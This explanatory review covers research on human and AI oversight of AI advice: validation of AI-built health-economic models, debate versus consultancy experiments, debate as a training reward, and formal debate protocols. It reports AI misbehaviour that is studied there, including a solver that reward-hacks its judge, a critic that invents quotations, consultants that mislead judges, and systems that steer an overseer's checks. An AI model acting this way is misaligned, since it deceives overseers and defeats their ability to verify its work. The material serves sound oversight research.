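Building a sound model from the start is harder, and passing the usual tests doesn't show that an AI system has done it. In *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2026), Chhatwal and colleagues had an AI system check an AI-written model of semaglutide as a treatment for liver disease. All 25 of the model's built-in checks passed, as did 11 tests with extreme inputs. But the checking system also reviewed the model's structure and found four faults:

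- The model listed a 12% yearly rate of patients stopping treatment but never used it.
- Patients had the same background risk of death at every age.
- The model charged for the drug for every living patient, including those at stages of the disease where it should not have.
- The model had no place for liver transplants.

The model's cost per QALY was $10,228, compared with $42,200 to $44,138 in a published study. The researchers think the gap comes mainly from the model's lower assumed drug price, not from the four faults. An overseer who received the model with its list of 36 passed tests would have seen no sign of either problem.

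Language models can also find inputs that produce a given result. In *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*, Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5 to rebuild a published model of an antidepressant. The code worked, but its results didn't match the published ones. ChatGPT identified three inputs that the original paper had not fully reported, including the drug's price, and offered to choose plausible values that would reproduce the published results. With those values, the results matched.

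This was a reasonable way to reconstruct a model, and the researchers were open about it. But an AI adviser could use the same method to choose inputs that produce a conclusion it already favours, as in the adjusted recall model. Matching a single known result with three free inputs is also weak evidence for the model, since many other combinations would match it too. NICE researchers have warned that the lack of established best-practice guidance raises concerns about the quality of AI-generated models.

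### What NICE has that an ordinary user lacks

None of these audits compared NICE with a similar body that accepts arguments in prose, so they can't show how many more faults reviewers find because they have a model. But the right to rerun the model clearly matters. The reports that Carroll and colleagues studied contained an average of about 8.5 new analyses each, and one contained 29. Reviewers with only a written argument could have objected to the same assumptions, but they couldn't have told the committee how much each one mattered.

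A user who asks an AI system for advice can have that right too, if the system supplies a working calculation. The user can also ignore the advice. But most users lack the time, and they don't have a team of specialists who know which assumptions are doubtful and where to find better data. Hill and colleagues thought that even many organisations, including scientific journals, might be unable to afford reviews as thorough as Australia's.

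A user's refusal also has less force than NICE's. A company that receives a negative draft recommendation stands to lose sales, so it has a reason to return with better evidence or a lower price. An AI system may have no such incentive, and it can write a new calculation in seconds without new evidence. An organisation could guard against this by accepting a revised model only if it lists every changed input and the evidence for each change.

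Single users also see too few cases to detect a consistent bias. Without independent models for 27 products, Miners and colleagues could not have shown that companies' figures leaned in one direction. NICE gave up part of this protection when it introduced single-product appraisals, in which only the company submits a model and the academics mainly criticise it. Chauhan and colleagues noted that this spares committees from having to reconcile two very different models. But an organisation that receives hundreds of AI recommendations a year could keep the protection by commissioning independent models for a random few.

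## Human judges with and without an opposing AI

When a drug company submits a model to NICE, an independent group looks for faults in the model. An organisation that relies on AI advice could give that job to a second AI system, which would argue against the first in a debate. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. If an AI system supplies a recommendation with only its own probability model, the arrangement is consultancy, because the same system chose everything the overseer sees in support of its conclusion.

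### Debates about ten unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent helps people correct mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government funded research into such flights and decided they weren't viable.

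Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side made three short arguments. Others questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Everyone then chose again. Participants were told not to look anything up.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
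|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Right at first, then switched | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Wrong at first, then switched | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Average confidence, before → after | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

The debate group started with more wrong answers, perhaps by chance, so it had more room to improve. But that doesn't explain why people who were wrong switched answers more often (35%) than people who were right (11%). After a consultancy, the two rates were almost the same (41% and 44%), as we would expect if people tended to believe whatever the consultant argued. The consultancy group also became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

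The 9-percentage-point difference in final accuracy is less certain. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 points in favour of debate. Consultancy also looks bad partly because of the experiment's design. If half the consultants argue for a false statement, a person who always believes the consultant will be right half the time, whereas a real adviser is usually right more often than that.

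Prior beliefs still mattered after a debate. The researchers had also asked a general question about each topic, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The share of people who chose the true specific statement rose from 20% to 44% among those who got the general question wrong, and from 62% to 70% among those who got it right. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judged a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

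### What 58% accuracy is worth

After a debate, 39 of the 92 participants still chose the false statement. Suppose an AI system's recall advice is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. The safety manager reads a debate about one recommendation and rejects it. If the manager, like the participants, is right 57.6% of the time, on both good and bad advice, a rejection is 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or 1.36, times as probable when the advice is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the advice is right fall to 4 ÷ 1.36, or 2.9 to 1, still a probability of about 75%.

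The manager should therefore treat the rejection as a reason to investigate further. A manager who always acted on such verdicts would be right 58% of the time, compared with 80% for following the system.

Judges' confidence helps identify the more reliable verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had judged a debate alone with those who went on to discuss it in groups, and found that 61% of the answers were right. Answers with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for a fuller check.

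### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also sorted participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. After the debate, a simple majority was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%, compared with 45.8% before the debate. This was the highest accuracy any of the methods achieved with human judges, but only two more groups were correct than with a simple majority.

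Voting would help even without the weighting. If each person is right with probability p and people make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 57.6%, this is about 61%. By the same reasoning, a panel would need about 70 people to be right 90% of the time. But people often share misconceptions. In groups where most members started with a mistaken general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, and adding more people like them would probably make the result worse.

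Discussion didn't help either. When people talked in small groups after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The debates had mixed effects on AI judges. Of five commercial models without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's accuracy improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Most of these models already had the relevant information, so a debate could add little. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when that argument came second.

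Carro and colleagues also built panels of AI judges and instructed some members to hold false beliefs. Panels of three identical models became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus (from 49.0% to 44.0%). Panels of seven judges with different models and assigned personalities became more accurate by deliberating (from 58.3% to 64.3%). The researchers varied the models and personalities together, so it's unclear which helped.

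### Why a hidden text made debate more useful

Human judges did much better in earlier experiments, where the debaters had read a text that the judges had not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from a university debating team, who argued about science fiction stories. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had AI debaters with reference sources argue about COVID-19 before judges with mainstream or sceptical views.

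| Experiment | What the debaters could cite | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human judges | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, human judges | Reference sources | 60% | 70% |
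| Carro and colleagues, human judges | No supplied sources | 49% | 58% |

If one debater quotes a misleading line from a hidden story, the other can quote the next line, and the judge knows that both are genuine. This lets the opponent add evidence as well as criticism. In the debates about supersonic aircraft, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers, but the judge couldn't confirm this. When the judge can read the text, the opponent has fewer new facts to reveal. According to Carro and colleagues, experiments by Zachary Kenton and others in 2024 found that without a hidden text, debate offered AI judges little benefit over answering the question directly.

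If the safety manager could judge as accurately as the people who judged Khan and colleagues' debates, rejecting advice from the system that is right 80% of the time would lower the chance that the advice is right to about 35%, and the manager should usually act on the rejection. A company's test records are similar to the hidden story because the manager doesn't have time to read them all. The company could let both AI systems search the records and have a program verify their quotations.

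Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. So an unopposed recommendation may become harder to assess as AI systems get better at arguing. However, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced their human debaters, possibly because it wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

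The COVID-19 experiment shows how much harm an unopposed adviser can do. When a consultant argued against people who had started with the right answer, only 49% kept it. People's stated confidence after consultancy had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After debate, their answers had improved, but their probabilities were still poor, with a Brier score of 0.231.

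### Rhetoric that an opponent doesn't cancel

Misleading rhetoric may still sway human judges when an opponent can point it out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered one side's arguments by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies, or by returning to information from the start of the debate so that it dominated the case. Together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so rhetoric that isn't selected this way may have a smaller effect.

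Only 30% of the people who saw an altered debate correctly identified the altered side. People whose written explanations of their verdicts focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This gives some reason to think that a judge does better with specific evidence to check, though these people may simply have read more carefully. A probability model could encourage judges to check specific evidence, or its figures could impress them the way jargon does.

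Speaking order may matter too. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some stories may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with an AI judge, which favoured the second speaker when that speaker could reply within the same round. An organisation can avoid most of this problem by having both sides write at the same time and varying which one the judge reads first.

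### Debate as a source of training rewards

Developers could also use debate to decide which answers to reward during training. For this to work, the judge has to label answers more accurately with an opponent's help than without it. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but they did not train any models.

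One AI model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge marked the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Unlike the consultants in the other experiments, the proposer didn't have to argue for an answer it thought was wrong, so this condition is closer to ordinary AI advice.

Adding a critic improved the judge's score in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. In those three pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong answers and was no more likely to reject right ones. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a second proposer defending its own answer worked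 less well than a critic.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less for itself. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own check in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. An overseer could make the same mistake by taking an opponent's presence as a sign that somebody has already checked the model.

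Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model with debate. The model solved mathematics problems and acted as the critic, while a weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure what the model had learned.

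Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to add comments that imitated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, it did not learn to do this, and its accuracy held up for much longer. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

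These gains depended on strict limits on the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Even with a limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to object anyway, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the solver without a critic to set out its solutions in numbered steps. This did worse than ordinary training without a critic. Numbered steps are not a probability model, but the result suggests that requiring a clear layout may not stop a system from learning to fool its judge.

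### An opponent for the recall model

A displayed probability model gives an opponent specific figures to dispute. In the recall example, an opponent with access to company records could show that the base probability should be 5%, or add the field inspection that the system left out. Either change would reverse the advice. Adding missing evidence may be an opponent's most useful contribution, since people often fail to notice what a model omits.

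An opponent could also submit a complete rival model. This would help against a system that makes several small adjustments in the same direction, as in the adjusted recall model, where objecting to only one figure might sound like quibbling. With a rival model, the manager can swap inputs between the two:

| Base probability | Each of the three ratios | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (system) | 2.6 (system) | 60% |
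| 5% (opponent) | 2.6 (system) | 48% |
| 8% (system) | 2 (opponent) | 41% |
| 5% (opponent) | 2 (opponent) | 30% |

The ratios account for more of the disagreement than the base probability does, so the manager should start with the evidence for them.

The opponent's figures need checking as well. If the manager just averages the two probabilities, each side can gain by exaggerating. An opponent that earns a reward for every rejection will probably find fault even with a sound model. The manager can limit both problems by accepting a changed input only if it comes with a certified record, and by letting the opponent agree with the original model without losing anything.

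The opponent should preferably be a different AI system. If two copies of one system overlooked the same evidence, the debate would only make the manager more confident in an incomplete model.

### A trial of debate over probabilities

In none of these experiments did the debaters argue over an explicit probability model. Michael and colleagues came closest, since their judges stated a probability for each answer after every round and the debaters could see it. The judge's score was:

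log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who moved from 70% to 90% on the right answer gained 0.36 points, so another round was worthwhile if the judge could expect more than a small improvement from it. The debaters also earned more when the judge gave their answer a higher probability. But they argued about the events of a story, not about a base probability or a likelihood ratio. Theorists have proposed debates with probabilities on sub-claims, partly to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can feasibly find.

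A trial could test the combination directly by giving safety managers, or people with similar training, recall recommendations in one of four versions:

| | No opponent | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prose rationale | Rationale only | Rationale and critique |
| Explicit model | Model only | Model and critique |

The researchers would invent the company records, so they would know the correct probability in each case. They would plant a fault in some of the recommendations, such as a double count, a missing inspection or several small adjustments that favour a recall, and leave the rest sound. They would not tell the opposing AI which recommendations were faulty. All participants would have the same records and the same amount of time, and would write down their own estimate before seeing the recommendation.

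The researchers would mainly measure how many faulty recommendations people accepted, how many sound ones they rejected, and whether they could identify the fault. They should also compare people's final probabilities with the correct ones, because someone can reject a faulty model for the wrong reason. A fifth group could receive the explicit model with comments from an AI checker that is not rewarded for winning. This would show whether any benefit comes from having an opponent or just from a second system checking the model.

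The trial would have to be much larger than the experiment by Carro and colleagues. If each person judges one recommendation, researchers would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct. Testing whether an opponent helps more with an explicit model than with prose would require about 700 people in each of the four main groups if the two benefits differ by 10 percentage points.

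## Debate protocols that put probabilities on each sub-claim

An opposing AI system must find a fault in a probability model before it can expose it, but in a long argument it may detect that the conclusion is wrong without being able to identify the mistaken step. Theorists have designed debates to get around this problem. In one, the opponent assigns a probability to each part of the argument. In another, it uses the argument's structure to decide which parts to check at random.

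### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) illustrates this problem of obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the number is prime, and neither can factor it. The honest system points to a primality test, which quickly shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. The honest system also proves that the test works.

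The dishonest system replies that the number has no factor below some value X and no factor above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest system can't tell which, because knowing would be a step towards factoring the number. The dishonest system can then keep splitting each range in two. After ten splits there are 1,024 ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor, since the number is the product of two primes. A judge who examines a few ranges will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

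The dishonest system can also attack the honest proof in the same way, by insisting that one of the proof's steps must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would fool a judge. The honest system could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one.

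The researchers ran into a harder version of the problem when people debated physics questions. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debated questions were beyond them. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and there was no easy way to find the flaw other than checking every step.

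Honest arguments were long too. One already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for any step reached so far was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step. Such small differences matter because they compound. If each of 30 steps independently had a 4% chance of being wrong, the whole argument would hold only 29% of the time (0.96³⁰). The evidence is a set of worked examples without success rates, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

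A debater can use formal logic to build such an argument for a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the "if" statement is false, and otherwise "A" itself is false. Exactly one step is wrong, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each step again in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

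Barnes and Christiano had already let debaters state probabilities, which required a careful scoring rule. Suppose a step is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever gave the higher probability to the right answer wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. If each debater's score is instead the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one when the step is true but 5.3 points less when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater scores 0.09 points less.

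Debaters also need a way to say that two steps can't both be right. The honest debater has to give the first step a probability of 50%, and the second a probability of zero if the first is true. Just giving each step 50% would leave open the possibility that both are true.

These rules made debates fairer but did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. This requires the argument to be small, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

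### Judging one step at a time

Random checks also require people to judge a step without seeing the rest of the argument. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this approach, called factored evaluation, on claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

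Several people judged each step, so the researchers had to decide how to combine their answers. The table shows three of the rules they tried on 49 arguments with an average of about four steps:

| A step passes if | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest estimate is above 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| The estimate a quarter of the way up is above 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
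| The middle estimate is above 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. The first rule did noticeably better, but the researchers found it only after seeing the results, and few other settings worked as well. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

Missing evidence again caused many of the errors. Under the second rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges overlooked that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer was excited about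 the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this gap because the rules allowed only quotations. Letting critics explain their objections might therefore improve the results, but Ought did not test this.

### A prover and an estimator

In the primality example, the honest system loses because it has to name the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the protocol so that the honest system only has to say how likely each step is to be true. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each sub-claim. Both have the rule that connects the sub-claims to the answer, such as "all of these must be true" or "most of these must be true".

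The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward in proportion to the probability the estimator assigned to the prover's answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. A program works out what these imply for the original claim.
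4. If the implied probability differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same measure.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgement takes the place of the implied probability.

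The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator first gives the product in the recall example a 75% chance of failing, but its probabilities for the sub-claims then imply a 50% chance. The prover gains 0.25 times that round's weight if it had said 75% was too high, and loses the same amount if it had said 75% was too low. The weights increase each round, so an honest prover that loses early can recover once the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the last claim.

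The estimator can win without finding the flaw. Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, claiming that each contains no factor, when exactly one does. The estimator can say that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one, which fits the low probability it gave to the number being prime. The prover now has to pick a range where the estimator is wrong. It will probably pick one with no factor, where the estimator gave the claim a 99% probability and the correct value is 100%, so the prover can gain only 0.01 times the weight. If the prover repeats this move, the error falls to 0.0001. The prover's reward for its original answer is also close to zero.

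A prover that secretly knew which range held the factor could pick that range and show that 99% was far too high. The proof deals with this by giving the estimator somewhat more computing power than the prover and letting it use the prover's abilities. The estimator can then produce probabilities that the prover can't reliably tell from the truth.

### Completeness, soundness and stability

An honest prover with a correct but delicate argument may earn little by exposing a dishonest estimator. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten steps, all of them true. The estimator can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every step a 90% probability of being true, which is only ten percentage points too low, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

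Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a stability condition. Let z be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let M(z) be the conclusion that follows from them. Now replace z with uncertain answers z′, each of which has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every ε and every such z′:

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε

The chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ times the largest chance of error on any one sub-claim. The smallest ρ for which this bound holds measures the argument's sensitivity, meaning how easily errors in a few sub-claims overturn the conclusion.

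If all ten steps of an argument must hold, its sensitivity is 10. It is at least 10 because, in the dishonest estimator's answers, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. It is at most 10 because the chance that at least one step is wrong never exceeds the sum of the steps' separate chances.

The main theorem has two parts, for a debate that breaks claims down d times:

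- **Completeness:** if an honest prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable, its expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average score to at most P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The allowance η can be as small as we like if the estimator has enough computing power.

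With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, an honest prover scores at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that gives the right answer only 60% of the time scores at most 0.0023 plus η, so training the prover to maximise its score rewards correct answers. Soundness doesn't require stability, but if the only available argument is too unstable, the prover loses even when it is right, which is safer than accepting a wrong answer.

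These guarantees concern average scores over many questions, so they support a way of training AI systems more than a verdict on one recall. The bound on the estimator's computing needs grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim, so each claim can have only a few. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because the construction needs the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that it keeps up with the prover's latest strategy.

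The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in the main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a sub-claim is wrong given the answers to others), but it should have used each sub-claim's overall chance of being wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as co-authors, found the mistake and fixed it, and the corrected theorem appears in the July 2026 version. As this error shows, the formal guarantee behind an oversight method can itself be one of the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues warn about.

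### Random checks guided by sensitivity

Four of the same researchers also published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). It drops the probabilities that sub-claims are true and uses probabilities only to choose which sub-claim to check. The prover breaks down its claim and states which sub-claims are true. The opponent then calculates the argument's sensitivity, and the prover loses immediately if this exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, and the prover has to break that one down in turn. A person judges the last claim reached, and the prover loses if it answered that claim wrongly.

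The calculation uses fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest ρ in the stability condition. A set of sub-claims is critical if the conclusion would reverse when exactly those sub-claims are wrong. The opponent gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, choosing the smallest total weight for which the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. That total is the sensitivity, ρ. The opponent then picks one sub-claim at random, with each sub-claim's probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims that the prover got wrong form a critical set, so the chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ.

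Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random then has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of exposing a lie. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9.

Now suppose the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. Being wrong about even one of them would reverse the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. One random check may have only a 2% chance of exposing a lie, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to be sure.

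When the argument has several levels, the opponent has to pick a false sub-claim at every level. With d levels, one run therefore catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. At a sensitivity of 4 and a depth of 3, this is 1/64. The chance that a lie survives n independent runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 293. The table compares this argument with two more delicate ones, each three levels deep:

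| What must hold at each level | Sensitivity | Chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for a 99% chance | Bottom-level claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 claimed | 4 (rounded up) | 1 in 64 | 293 | 970,299 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 | 970,299 |
| All ten steps | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 1,000 |

If a person needs five minutes for each judgement, 293 runs take about three working days, while judging all 970,299 claims would take about 40 working years. But random checks don't save time on the argument in which all ten steps must hold, because judging all 1,000 claims once is quicker than doing 4,603 runs. The reviewer should judge every claim in such an argument or ask for a different one.

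The new protocol has stronger guarantees than the prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. The opponent doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so an ordinary program could replace it for simple rules such as a majority vote.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses people only to answer separate questions can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least 4 and the argument is three levels deep, a protocol that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgements.

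An overseer could use sensitivity to choose between arguments. In the recall example, three reports with a likelihood ratio of 3 raise the probability of failure from 10% to 75%, but losing any one of them lowers it to 50%. If we accept the starting probability of 10%, the argument has a sensitivity of 3. With five such reports, the probability would be 96%, and the advice would change only if at least three of them were worthless. The sensitivity would be 5/3, and checking one report at random would expose a false conclusion at least 60% of the time. The manager therefore has reason to prefer several independent pieces of evidence to an argument in which every step must hold, even if both end at the same probability.

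### When the human checker makes mistakes

The protocols described so far assume that the person who judges the last claim is always right. Zhang and colleagues, whose conference organiser checked a schedule one requirement at a time, allow for human mistakes and use a single AI system with no opponent.

Each check has two relevant probabilities. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. Then the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

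1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by this number after every passed check. They accept the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. They reject it at the first failed check, or when they run out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below δ however the AI system adapts its answers. For a true claim, a lower bound on the chance of acceptance comes from multiplying the chance that the system answers adequately by the chance that the person checks correctly, for each check, and then multiplying the results together.

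Each extra check therefore lowers the chance of acceptance for false and true claims alike. In one numerical example, a correctly performed check lets a false claim through 20% of the time. The person performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and gets slightly worse with each one, and the AI system always answers true claims adequately:

| Checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Highest chance of rejecting a true claim |
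|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | Below 0.001% | 19.9% |
| 12 | Below 0.001% | 22.0% |

If the organisation wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both limits. These reliability figures are assumptions, not measurements of people.

Sometimes there is also no suitable length for a review. Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements, the organiser checks one at random each time and is right 90% of the time, and δ is 5%. If only one requirement is false, each check has a 0.9% chance of exposing it, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks. But the chance of performing 332 checks without a mistake is practically zero (0.9³³²), so the theorem gives no useful assurance that a true claim will pass.

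Follow-up questions alone don't solve this problem, because the AI system's answers can influence what the organiser asks next. If the organiser picks a requirement at random only one time in five and otherwise follows the conversation, the number of passed checks needed rises to 1,663. An overseer can still learn from the conversation, but only the randomly chosen checks provide a guarantee against a system that steers the conversation.

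The same difficulty affects the 293 random checks in the 99-paper example. If people wrongly reject a true bottom-level claim 2% of the time, a sound argument has only a 0.3% chance of surviving all 293 checks. An organisation could count a claim as false only if three people separately reject it, which would cut the chance of wrongly rejecting the whole argument to about 0.2%. But this works only if their mistakes are independent, and many of Ought's judges overlooked the same missing evidence.

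### What the theorems assume about people

Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. treat human judgement as an oracle, a source that gives a fixed answer to any question and defines which answer is correct. If most people share a misconception, the misconception counts as the truth in these papers' theorems. Zhang et al. allow for mistakes, but someone has to supply limits on how often they happen. Those limits must hold even when an AI system presents accurate information in a confusing way, so an average success rate from ordinary use isn't enough to set them.

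Many disagreements about a recall model don't have an answer that a person can check. In the adjusted recall model, the system raised each likelihood ratio from 2 to 2.6. A protocol could turn this into the sub-claim "the ratio is at least 2.6" and send it to a person to judge. But if the records don't show whether the sub-claim is true, the person's answer will be little better than a guess, even if the protocol selected the most useful question.

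People also have to agree on the rule that connects the sub-claims to the conclusion. In the example of the 99 papers, the guarantee covers false statements about the listed papers but not whether the list is complete. A prover that left out twenty unfavourable papers could answer every question about the rest truthfully. The missing field inspection in the recall example is the same kind of omission. The theorems assume that the rule gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims are answered correctly, so somebody has to check for omissions separately.

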